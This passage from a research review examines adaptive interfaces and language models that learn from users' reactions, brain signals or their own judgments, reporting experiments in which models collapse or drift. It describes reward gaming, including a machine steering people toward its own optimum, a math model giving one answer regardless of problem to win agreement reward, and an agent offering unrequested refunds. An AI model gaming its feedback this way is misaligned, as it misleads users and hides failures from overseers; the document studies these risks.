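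Other evidence that users learned doesn't depend on the estimates. Participants tracked the target better in the second half of the session than in the first, although they faced the same eight combinations of settings in both. The decoder started afresh in every trial, so the improvement most likely came from the users. This result doesn't show what they learned or whether a fast decoder made them learn less.

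Waggoner proposes separating the user's learning from the algorithm's by adding small random changes to the decoder. These would produce cursor movements that neither the user nor the algorithm had caused, and researchers could measure how the user responds. Search engines similarly move results to random ranks to find out how much position matters. Longer experiments that don't keep resetting the decoder would also help distinguish temporary adjustments from lasting ones.

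The problem is more serious for a developer who wants to know whether a deployed system is still improving. If users learn to compensate for a decoder that is getting worse, combined performance can stay level or even rise.

### A machine with a different goal

In the muscle experiment, the decoder's objective included reducing the user's tracking error. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the machine's goal conflicts with the person's. They ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people.

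Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to choose a number *h*, while an algorithm chose a number *m* that they couldn't see. They saw only a bar, with instructions to make it as small as possible. The height of the bar was the person's cost, which depended on both *h* and *m*. The machine's cost was

½*m*² − *hm* + *h*²

which is the same as ½(*m* − *h*)² + ½*h*². Whatever the person does, the machine's cheapest reply is to copy it by choosing *m* = *h*. But the machine would do best if both numbers were zero, and the researchers designed the person's cost so that the person would do best elsewhere.

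A simplified example shows what can happen. Suppose the person's cost is (*h* − 1)² + (*m* − 2)², so that the person would ideally like *h* to be 1 and *m* to be 2. (The experiments used a different quadratic cost for the person, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.)

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
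| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the person treats *m* as given and chooses *h* = 1, and the machine copies it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player takes the other's response into account. A person who realises the machine copies them can raise *h* to 1.5, which brings *m* closer to 2.

To reach its own optimum, the machine has to stop copying and follow a different rule, such as *m* = −*h*/2. If the person then raises *h* toward 1, *m* moves further from 2. The person finds the lowest bar at *h* = 0, where their cost is 5. Trying *h* = 1 or *h* = −1 raises it to 6.25. The person can experiment freely and will correctly conclude that 0 is best under this rule, but nothing they try reveals what the bar would look like if the machine followed another one. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response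 rule that makes the leader's preferred outcome the other player's best choice.

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted *m* to reduce its cost, at seven different speeds. At the slowest speed, people's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they were close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading, which was better for the person. A fast machine helped people here, whereas a fast decoder hindered them in the muscle experiment. This is probably because the machine's quick adjustments amounted to a constant rule, *m* = *h*, which people could learn and use, while the fast muscle decoder kept changing its rule.

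In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it, chose the best rule given that estimate, and repeated the process as people adapted to the new rule. In theory, this process ends when each side correctly predicts how the other responds, which game theorists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. People's ways of responding shifted significantly toward this equilibrium, although the shift in the actions wasn't significant. People did better as a result, while the machine did worse.

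The third experiment had the opposite result. The machine tried pairs of slightly different rules, compared its own costs under each, and moved toward the rule with the lower cost. Over repeated rounds, the outcome shifted toward the machine's optimum, which left the participants worse off. By the end, the machine's costs weren't significantly different from the lowest possible, although its rule still differed from the one the theory predicted.

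Throughout, people's behaviour was consistent with the best response to the machine's rule at the time. They ended up worse off even though they did what the bar rewarded. The algorithm needed only its own score and the chance to try variations, not an estimate of what people wanted. A system that learns from reactions by reinforcement also has that score and that chance.

A typing interface trained to minimise corrections might learn to trigger a slow confirmation menu after each one, because this makes corrections rarer. Users would then sensibly leave small mistakes alone, and the interface would appear from the log to seldom need correcting. The simulated recommenders that shifted people's preferences gained engagement in a similar way, by changing the people whose behaviour determined their score.

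No one has shown that real interfaces do this. Chasnov and colleagues deliberately built the conflict into the game, each side controlled only one number, and participants couldn't switch to another product or complain to anyone. But their results show that adapting carefully and rationally doesn't protect a person from a machine that is optimising something else.

### Training an interface without any reward

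If a reaction is such a risky goal, a developer might try to avoid reactions altogether. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained interfaces without any ratings, labels or information about what the user was trying to do. Their score is the mutual information between the user's commands and what happens on the screen, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It has two parts:

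- how much the command reveals about what happens next, given the current situation, and
- how much the current situation reveals about the command.

The first part measures how much control the user has. A button that does nothing gives the user no control, because knowing it was pressed doesn't help predict what happens next. But this part is the same for a good keyboard and one with all its letters shuffled, because each key still reliably produces one letter. It also stays the same if left and right are swapped, just as the error in the one-dimensional model did when both signs changed.

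The second part is meant to solve this problem. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. Someone typing on a shuffled keyboard hits wrong keys, so their commands are harder to predict from the situation. A frustrated user who always gives the same command would be perfectly predictable, so the score also rewards variety in the commands overall.

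The researchers tested the score on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. It correlated moderately with how well people did at their tasks (an average rank correlation of 0.43). In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the one people performed best with.

The researchers then used the score to train interfaces. Twelve people tried to move a cursor with a mouse whose movements the software distorted. The software started with a random interface, measured the score over ten attempts, chose new settings and repeated the process. In less than 30 minutes, it found interfaces that let people reach their goals faster than a random interface did. One of the researchers also trained an interface to play a moon-landing game with hand gestures.

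The score doesn't depend on approval, so a system can't raise it by being pleasant. But it also doesn't account for what the user wanted. Take a wheelchair that responds to two commands, left and right. On a good chair, the rider gives each command half the time, depending on where they want to go. The chair's next movement reveals each command exactly, so the score is 1 bit, the maximum for two commands. Now take a faulty chair that veers left or right at random, so that the rider uses every command to steer back. The commands are just as varied, and the direction of each veer reveals the command exactly, so this chair also scores 1 bit.

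The score therefore doesn't show whether a user is in control or constantly making up for the machine's mistakes. In the mouse experiment, Reddy and colleagues could confirm that the interface had improved because they knew where people were trying to move the cursor, information the training never used.

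## Brain responses and self-made labels as training signals

Software that has no data on where the user is trying to move the cursor needs another training signal. It can use signs in the user's brain activity that something has gone wrong, or it can infer the target from the cursor's movements and treat that inference as the right answer.

### Error-related potentials

When people notice a mistake, the electrical activity at their scalp changes within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential and measure it with electrodes on the head (EEG). *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) traces most of the research to experiments in the early 1990s in which people had to respond quickly and sometimes got it wrong. The voltage dipped 50–200 milliseconds after a wrong response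 and usually rose again at 200–500 milliseconds. Later studies found similar changes when a machine did something other than what the person commanded, and even when people only watched a machine make an error.

A machine could therefore learn from its user's brain without the user doing anything. The software first needs a calibration session, in which the machine makes errors on purpose, usually in 20–30% of trials, and a classifier learns to recognise the brain's responses to these errors.

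Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, used such responses to guide a cursor. Participants watched it jump between the points of a grid that had a target in one corner. For the first 600 jumps, the cursor moved at random while the software learned to distinguish responses to jumps straight toward the target from those to jumps at least 135° off course. For sixteen people, the software then classified the brain response to every jump as good or bad and made the cursor more likely to repeat directions that had drawn good responses.

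| Average jumps to reach the target | Random cursor | Guided by brain responses | Simulated perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The participants didn't know that they were influencing the cursor. The guidance also worked on the larger grid, although the classifier had not been trained on any data from it.

But the participants were told to judge whether each jump was acceptable for reaching the target and to press one of two keys. The system recorded these key presses but didn't use them. The experiment therefore shows that a brain response can stand in for a deliberate judgement, but not that people would respond as clearly if they weren't judging the jumps.

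### A robot that learned from missed and detected errors

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used the user's brain response as the only reward for a robot arm that had to learn what three hand gestures meant. The user made a gesture, and the robot moved left, right or forward. The robot received a reward of 0 if a classifier detected an error-related potential, and 1 otherwise. The classifier had been trained on the participant's brain responses to 360 robot movements that the participant only watched, 40 of which were deliberately wrong.

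Seven people used a simulated robot and seven used a real one, with two people taking part in both.

| | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements detected as errors | 95% | 87% |
| Right movements recognised as right | 86% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of these two) | 91% | 90% |
| Wrong movements by the robot | 9.6 of 90 | 4.9 of 60 |

The simulated robot made wrong movements significantly less often in the second half of the session than in the first. Before the session, it had already practised each gesture three times on recordings from another person, with simulated perfect feedback. One participant also tried the method without this practice, and the robot still learned.

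The software's accuracy varied widely between people. For two of the seven users of the real robot, it missed 50% and 43% of the errors. A missed error does more harm than a false alarm, because it gives the robot a full reward for a wrong movement. To make such rewards rarer, Kim and colleagues checked two overlapping stretches of brain activity after each movement and gave the reward only if neither contained an error response. Even so, the real robot made more wrong movements with the people whose errors the software missed more often.

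A system can still learn the right behaviour when the software misses some errors. For the participant with 50% error detection, the software recognised 96% of right movements. If the robot starts by choosing at random among its three movements, two-thirds of its choices are wrong and half of those earn a reward, so about half of all rewards go to wrong movements. Even so, the robot learns to prefer right movements, because they earn a reward 96% of the time and wrong ones only 50% of the time. In the 70/80 model, by contrast, wrong outputs earned rewards at a higher rate than right ones.

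Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, tested how well a decoder can learn from unreliable error signals. Their simulated user produced an error signal whenever the cursor was more than 20° off the intended direction, and the simulation reversed a share of these signals at random. The decoder needed signals that were right more than 50% of the time. At 60%, its median error was about 30% higher than with more reliable signals, and at 80% it eventually did as well as with perfect ones.

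These reversals were random. A detector that was right 80% of the time but always missed slow drifts to the left could train the decoder to drift left.

### What the response measures

An error-related potential can only reflect what the user believes. The participants in the robot experiment knew what each gesture was supposed to do, so their belief was a good guide to the truth. A user's belief would be a poor guide to whether a tax calculation is right if the user can't check it.

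It is also unclear whether the response is specific to errors. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues note that parts of it resemble the brain's responses to conflicting or rare stimuli, and that researchers still disagree about what its parts mean. Its timing and shape vary even between studies with similar tasks. After comparing many studies, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not settle on a standard waveform for any type of error.

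In the robot experiment, the classifier may have learned partly to recognise unusual events, because only 11% of the movements in the calibration session were wrong. This explanation doesn't fit the cursor experiment, where the calibration jumps were random and relatively few went straight toward the target. Zander and colleagues also found that the response changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the target, which they interpret as how much the jump violated the person's expectations.

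In that experiment, people presumably expected the cursor to do what it was supposed to do. In longer use, what users expect can differ from what the machine should do. A better but unfamiliar route might provoke an error response, and a familiar mistake might stop provoking one. The second case could produce self-confirming drift. As a machine repeated a mistake, its user would react less, and the software would count the missing reaction as approval.

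Kim and colleagues expect frequent errors to weaken the brain's error response, but say researchers still need to study this. Frequent errors don't necessarily eliminate the response, since one experiment in the review recorded it in two people watching a robot that was wrong 80% of the time. But such experiments are too short to show what happens to the response after people have lived with the same fault for months.

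Because the response is involuntary, it avoids some of the problems with thanks and ratings. People can't easily produce it out of politeness, or suppress it because complaining is tiring. But a system that learns from these reactions could still game them without the user's cooperation, by making mistakes too small to notice, making mistakes so regularly that the user expects them, or finding outputs that the classifier misreads. Neither experiment gave the machine much opportunity to do this, since the cursor could move in at most eight directions and the robot had three movements.

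Involuntary signals also create a problem of consent, because people can't withhold a reaction they don't know they are giving. Zander and colleagues warn that a system using these signals could pursue an agenda against the user's interests, and argue that users should be fully informed about its goals and actions. They imagine a future electronic book that changes its story according to the reader's emotional responses. That may be harmless in a novel, but a news service that worked the same way would learn to write whatever its readers enjoyed.

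### When a decoder labels its own data

If no error signal is available, the software can try to create its own labels. The simplest method fails completely. Suppose that a decoder turns neural activity *z* into cursor velocity *Wz*, and that the software uses these velocities as the right answers when it refits the weights. It then looks for new weights *W*′ that minimise

Σ ‖*W*′*z*ₜ − *Wz*ₜ‖²

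The smallest possible value is zero, and *W*′ = *W* achieves it. If the recorded activity varies enough, this is the only solution, so refitting returns the same decoder, whether it was right or wrong. If the cursor always goes 30° to the left of where the user wants, the labels are also 30° too far left, and the refit reproduces the fault with a perfect score, no matter how much data of the same kind is added.

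Machine-learning researchers call this self-training, and the labels pseudo-labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives the general form, in which a new model minimises its error against the old model's predictions. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a similar result for models that sort data into two classes. They showed that, without a limit on the size of the weights, a model that makes the same predictions as the old one is always among the best solutions.

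Limiting the weights helps because it forces the model to leave a margin between the classes. The assumption that the real classes are separated by a gap comes from outside the model. If the data shift slightly, the old boundary still labels most examples correctly, and refitting moves it back toward the middle of the gap.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on school portraits labelled by gender. A model trained on photographs from 1905–1935 was 98% accurate on others from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%. Self-training gradually through the intervening years raised it to 84% with the limit on the weights, but only to 77% without it. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the error can double every two steps, even when the steps are small and unlabelled data is unlimited.

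### Inferring the target from the cursor's path

The way people use a cursor provides a different kind of outside information. They usually head for one place at a time, and they steer the cursor back when it goes off course. Wilson, Stein and colleagues built a recalibration method on these two facts in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*.

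They first measured how quickly decoders go out of date, using 73 sessions recorded over five years from T5, a man with a spinal cord injury. Decoder weights fitted to different parts of the same session typically differed by an angle of about 41°, compared with 71° for sessions one to two weeks apart.

The method infers the user's target with a hidden Markov model, which uses noisy signals to estimate a changing quantity that cannot be observed directly.

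1. The software divides the screen into 400 cells. It assumes that the target is in one of them, and that every 20 milliseconds there is a 99.9% chance that the target stays where it is.
2. It assumes that the cursor tends to move toward the target, with more scatter in its direction when it is close.
3. From the cursor's recorded positions and velocities, it computes the most likely sequence of targets and how confident it can be at each moment.
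4. It labels each moment with the direction and distance from the cursor to the inferred target, and refits the decoder to those labels.

The refit minimises

Σ *w*ₜ ‖(*h*ₜ − *p*ₜ) − *W*′*z*ₜ‖²

where *h* is the inferred target, *p* is the cursor's position, and *w* is the square of the model's confidence.

In the earlier example, the decoder sends the cursor 30° too far left. The user sees this and keeps steering until the cursor reaches the target. The software can infer the target from the whole path, so it labels the early, off-course part as an attempt to reach that target. These labels differ from the decoder's original outputs, and refitting the decoder to them reduces the 30° error.

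Wilson and colleagues compared their method with several others. The supervised version used the true targets. Retrospective target inference labels only the moments before a selection, as in the earlier example where the user selects the letter R. Two alignment methods, factor-analysis stabilisation and a neural network called ADAN, transform new neural activity to resemble activity from a reference day, so that the old decoder still works without inferred targets.

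When T5's neural activity had changed fairly little between two sessions, the hidden Markov model and both alignment methods achieved about 90% of the supervised score. All three failed when the activity had changed a lot. Wilson and colleagues then simulated a user whose neural activity shifted for 60 days, and compared recalibrating in a single step from the first day with recalibrating repeatedly along the way.

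| Seconds to reach a target after 60 simulated days | Single step | Repeated recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Factor-analysis stabilisation | 8.6 | about 3 |
| Supervised recalibration | – | 1.5 |

A decoder that kept its original weights took 9.6 seconds.

Repeated stabilisation did worse because each alignment built on the previous ones, including their mistakes. Wilson and colleagues let these mistakes accumulate until the decoder was misaligned by at least 70°, then tried each method for five more days. Both target-based methods removed much of the error, but stabilisation couldn't, however much data it had, because it used no information about where the user was trying to go.

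The user's corrections seem to be essential for recovering from a bad decoder. The hidden Markov model failed on old recordings when the decoder was badly wrong, but recovered from equally bad decoders in the simulation. In the recordings, T5 had been responding to a different decoder, so he was not correcting the new one's mistakes.

T5 then used the method over 28 days, with no supervised recalibration after the first day. He reached targets faster with it than with stabilisation or with a fixed decoder that corrected only for shifts in average activity. This test covered one person in six sessions. The five years of recordings provided only pairs of days to compare, so the evidence for stability beyond a month comes from simulation.

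The method therefore stops working if users get used to a cursor that falls short and no longer correct it. Weighting by the model's confidence is not a dependable safeguard either, because it improved the results on T5's data but worsened them for a second man, T11, who used his interface for email, reading and web browsing. Wilson and colleagues found this because T11 also did separate tasks with known targets.

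A user's corrections can help train a decoder even without an inferred target. In another version of their simulation, Gürel and Mehring trained a decoder to reduce the size and variability of the user's control signals, on the theory that people work harder when they have to correct the cursor. The simulated user reached nearly all targets. However, a real user who stopped trying would also produce smaller signals, which would look like an improvement by this measure.

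A similar method can replace the calibration session for error-related potentials. In an experiment described by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, eight people each chose a target among 25 positions and watched a cursor move. For every possible target, the software labelled each move as correct or mistaken, then favoured the target whose labels best matched the brain responses. The cursor reached 6.9 correct targets on average, compared with 4.0 after ordinary calibration. But it also reached 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 0.1, probably because the early labels were poor.

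### Confirmation bias

A model has more trouble unlearning wrong labels when nobody corrects its outputs. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers that learn from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. The classifier guesses labels for the unlabelled pictures and trains on its guesses. When a guess is wrong, training makes the classifier more confident in it and more resistant to change, which the paper calls confirmation bias. The same risk arises when a language model judges its own work.

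With 4,000 labelled pictures from a ten-category collection, the basic method misclassified 11.4% of held-out pictures, even though it fitted its training labels closely. Arazo and colleagues then trained the classifier on blends of two pictures and their labels, which discourages overconfidence. This cut the error rate to 7.2%, but with only 500 labelled pictures the rate was 32.1%.

Part of the difficulty was that a typical training batch of 100 then contained only one picture with a true label. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of truly labelled pictures for every batch, so that the guessed labels would not outweigh the true ones. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias worsens as true labels become scarcer, and suggests that it may develop mostly early in training. If so, a few true labels at the start could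 help more than the same number later.

A person whose cursor goes the wrong way will usually try to bring it back. This gives interfaces an advantage over image classifiers, which get no reaction when they mislabel a picture. The advantage depends on the user noticing the mistake and having the energy to respond.

### Training on sentences the user has confirmed

An interface can ask the user what they meant instead of guessing. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, known as T15, who used an implanted interface at home for more than 3,800 hours. It turned his attempted speech into text and let him control a computer cursor.

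After each sentence, T15 could correct the text and then rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. While he used the system, the speech decoder updated itself in the background on sentences he had confirmed as correct and on prompted sentences he could choose to read at the start of the day. About two-thirds of new sentences went into training and the rest into a validation set. The software mixed new sentences with examples from three earlier days, and kept an update only if it improved performance on the validation set.

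These ratings are explicit feedback, and T15 was unusually well placed to give them because he knew what he had tried to say. He also had a reason to be accurate, since he knew the system would learn from his answers. The researchers told him to be strict and to count even "cat" in place of "cats" as a mistake. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences, but Card and colleagues could not check this independently.

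If T15 tended to accept slightly wrong sentences, the validation set would not reveal it, because its labels came from the same ratings. Relying on confirmed sentences could also make the training data too easy. Of about 183,000 sentences, T15 rated 53% as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and left 26% as mostly correct. Longer sentences were less likely to be entirely correct, so they were probably underrepresented in the decoder's training data.

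The researchers were more cautious with the cursor, updating its decoder only from calibration tasks in which the software knew the target. To check the speech decoder, they periodically asked T15 to repeat sentences shown on a screen and compared the decoded text with the true words. Accuracy was above 99% when he tried to speak aloud and 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently. Mouthing was faster and less tiring, and he came to prefer it at home.

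## Small reading errors over months of learning from users

T15 confirmed which outputs were right, but few users do, so most assistants need another way to judge which of the day's attempts are good enough to learn from. In the shopping experiments, Kongsilp compared several judges to see how their mistakes affect a model that trains every night, for weeks or months, on the attempts they approve.

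### Work by day, training by night

Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", each lasting from 14 days to a year. In most of them, a very small language model (600 million parameters) shopped in WebShop, a simulated store with 1,000 products. The model read a request, searched, opened product pages, and either bought something or ran out of its 15 steps. WebShop scores a purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request in type, features, options and price. Buying nothing scores 0, and anything below 0.5 counts here as a failure.

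A simulated user reacted to each of the day's 30 attempts, and the judge decided which ones became lessons that night. Each morning's exam had 50 unpractised tasks and a top score of 100. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, using five lives for each.

| Judge | What it goes by | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63 |
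| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| Self-judgment | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self-judgment with the user's words | The same review, plus what the user said | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

When the true outcome was the judge, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Nearly all of this gain came from learning to finish a purchase, and the model got no better at choosing products. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases averaged 67 points, for an overall score of about 13. By day 14 it bought something in 99% of tasks, and its purchases averaged 63 points. In lives that "collapsed", the model had almost stopped buying anything. These results may therefore not carry over to subtler skills.

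The stated verdict never accepted a failed attempt, but it accepted at most seven attempts per life, because the user said "perfect" only after a flawless purchase. Three of its lives reached 54–61, and the other two stayed at 14–19.

### Models that judge themselves

The self-judging models learned quickly at first, averaging 55 on day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, each had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then ran five models with the user's words for a year. They peaked at about 52 on day 6, were back at their starting level of 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year, with three of the five at zero. The only year-long run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week.

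Scores fell from around 50 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14 in all the designs Kongsilp tried. New lessons might have been overwriting old ones in the model's add-on weights, but slowing the learning, or freezing the older weights and adding new ones, didn't stop the decline.

The lessons themselves are a likelier cause, since 17–47% of those that the self-judging models accepted were failures. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suggest why such judges err. They planted errors in answers and had a small model revise each answer twice, once with a user's comment and once without. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, they asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare the two. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, but only 72% if it too had needed the comment. A model that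 judges its own work is likewise least reliable on the mistakes it doesn't know how to fix.

However, the comparison with the true outcome isn't entirely fair, because the lives that used it as the judge had no retries. When any other judge rejected an attempt, the model tried again with a hint. If the judge accepted the second try, the software trained the model on it and also taught the model to prefer it to the first. This extra training could account for some of the decline under the other judges.

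Larger models can also go wrong when they judge themselves. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times, and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. But when the model was trained on a large set of competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400–600 updates and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. The model had learned to give the same final answer almost regardless of the problem, which guaranteed agreement and hid the failure from anyone watching only the reward.

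### A separate reader of reactions

Kongsilp instead used a second small model, the reader, to judge each attempt from the user's reaction without seeing the attempt itself. The reader's weights stay frozen during a life, so the shopping model can't change how the reader judges it. On 302 recorded reactions, the reader was right 82.6% of the time on day 0 and 82.8% on day 14.

The first version of the reader learned from about 45,000 reactions, most of them from real chats with satisfaction labels. Four of its five lives ended at 34–59 after 14 days, and the fifth never accepted a lesson. The test was easy because the simulated user had one stock kind of sentence for each outcome. When Kongsilp tested this reader on harder reactions, it took both "I guess that'll do" and warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise.

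The second version learned from a much larger model's judgements, including those of sarcastic and politely unhappy replies written for the purpose. Kongsilp also set a confidence threshold below which the reader abstains, so that it would accept no more than 3% of the reactions that the larger model considered negative. Kongsilp made the simulated user more realistic as well. If the assistant bought nothing, the user gave up about half the time, often politely, and otherwise repeated the request or said nothing.

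Three of the five lives fell to 0–3 on the first day and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three messages in which users politely gave up, such as the farewell about the loafers, but which the reader had scored as successes. The other two reached 55 and 57.

A rough calculation shows why this wasn't just bad luck. An untrained model fails to buy anything in about 24 of its first 30 tasks, so about 12 users give up. In a later test on recorded reactions, this reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, it would count about two failures as successes on the first night. These failures also carried extra weight because training treated every step of an attempt as a separate example. A failed attempt can run to 15 steps, while a successful purchase takes three or four, so one failure could outweigh four successes. Kongsilp repeated the experiment,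 counting each attempt once and waiting for five lessons to accumulate before training, but two of the five lives still collapsed.

A collapsed model can't easily recover, because it no longer produces successes to learn from. Users keep giving up politely, the reader counts some of their farewells as successes, and the model learns again not to buy. In the three collapsed lives, 96–100% of all lessons were failures.

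### Waiting for a clear verdict

The third version of the reader first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. The model therefore learns nothing from thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance, silence, or moving on without comment.

On the same recorded reactions, this version misread only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints. At that rate, with 12 give-ups on the first day, about one life in nine should start with a bad lesson. One of the five lives did, and it fell to zero and stayed there. The other four were at 53–60 on day 14, compared with 63 for the true outcome.

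This improvement came partly because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail the test, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers farewell. A larger model wouldn't necessarily read reactions better. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

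After two weeks, the four surviving lives began to decline. They were at 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They had too few lessons, because the cautious reader accepted only 10–13% of the model's good attempts. That left about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from the true outcome.

Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, but doubts that scarcity alone explains the fade, because lives with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. However, those lives ended on day 14, when the later ones were also still doing well. Repetition may have contributed. The 150 examples replayed each night make up roughly 40–50 lessons, so a lesson drops out after two or three days when there are 20 new ones a day, but stays for about three weeks when there are two. The model may then fit too closely to a few old purchases. The retries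 are another possible cause. To test scarcity directly, Kongsilp suggests limiting a life judged by the true outcome to two lessons a day.

Plentiful, correct judgements don't guarantee lasting gains either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with an automatic checker that rewarded only correct ones. In one long run, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200. Several series of shorter runs showed the same rise and fall. Lin thinks continued training made the model rely on an ever narrower set of solutions. Because the measured score collapsed, developers could see the problem and go back to an earlier version of the model. When the judge relies on users' reactions, its scores may not show such a problem.

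### Sincere thanks for failed work

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. In one case, the customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer wrote, "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide. That is all I needed." The third reader gave this message 100 points with a confidence of 0.99.

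The reader interpreted the message correctly, since the customer was satisfied, but the customer didn't know that the agent had failed. Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The table shows the average share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed on day 0 and day 30.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) | All tasks |
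|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| Reader of reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |

Each judge was tested in only three lives, and the difference between the judges over all tasks was not statistically significant. On airline tasks, though, the three lives judged by the true outcome all ended at 35%, while those judged by the reader ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. A 600-million-parameter model didn't collapse in the same way, apparently because it took in few lessons.

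Scores also declined overall when the models learned from the true outcome. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, and this may have narrowed their skills. Kongsilp ran no untrained lives here, so it is unclear how much the scores would have changed without training.

The experiments point to three problems that need different remedies. Reading feedback more accurately can identify customers who politely give up, and more lessons might prevent the gradual decline if a shortage of lessons is the cause. But when customers don't know the outcome, even a perfect reading of their feedback would show only that they are satisfied.

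A stricter judge doesn't solve this last problem. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a simple statistical model that repeatedly generates data, keeps what a judge accepts and retrains on it. They proved that the model ends up with the judge's estimates, including their errors. Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate starts at 6 and the judge's estimate is 11. Retraining moves the model's estimate upward, so its error shrinks from 4 to 0 as it reaches 10, then grows to 1 as it settles at 11. Making the judge stricter changes how fast this happens, but the model still settles at 11.

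### How much damage one bad lesson can do

To find out what distinguished good lives from bad ones, Kongsilp pooled the first 14 days of 97 WebShop lives. Lives with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exactly opposite. It was −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and all ended at 60–63.

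This correlation is partly circular. Once a model has stopped buying, almost anything its judge accepts is a failure, so any collapse raises the share of failed lessons, whatever its cause. The correlation also mostly reflects differences between judges. Among the self-judging lives alone, the share of failed lessons did little to predict which ones would end well.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the models start at about the same level and none has collapsed yet. Of the 20 WebShop lives with a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. None of the other 13 collapsed. One ended at 6, but it had never learned anything, and the other 12 ended at 28 or above.

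Even this comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because five of the six collapsed lives had the second version of the reader, which could have harmed them in other ways too. Adding a failed attempt to the first night of randomly chosen lives would show whether a bad first night causes collapse. The number of bad first nights also depends on how often users give up politely, which Kongsilp chose when designing the simulated user. Real users may be ruder, or may leave without saying anything.

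A service that learns from millions of people is unlikely to collapse because of one farewell, since a single lesson would be a tiny part of each update. But a consistent bias, such as customers thanking an agent for refunds it shouldn't have given, doesn't average out. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a related case in which an agent learns by storing memories of past conversations. Over 100 simulated rounds, a customer-service agent came to associate refunds with high ratings. The change was abrupt, and specific incidents could trigger it. In one example, the agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for.

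### Studies in which the gains lasted

The clearest success comes from *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), in which people played a game with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes, but only the person knew which three to five were the targets. The person described the targets, the model selected shapes, and the person responded with remarks such as "good" or "deselect the last one". After each round of games, the original version of the model used these remarks to label each selection as good or bad, and the researchers retrained the playing model on those labelled good.

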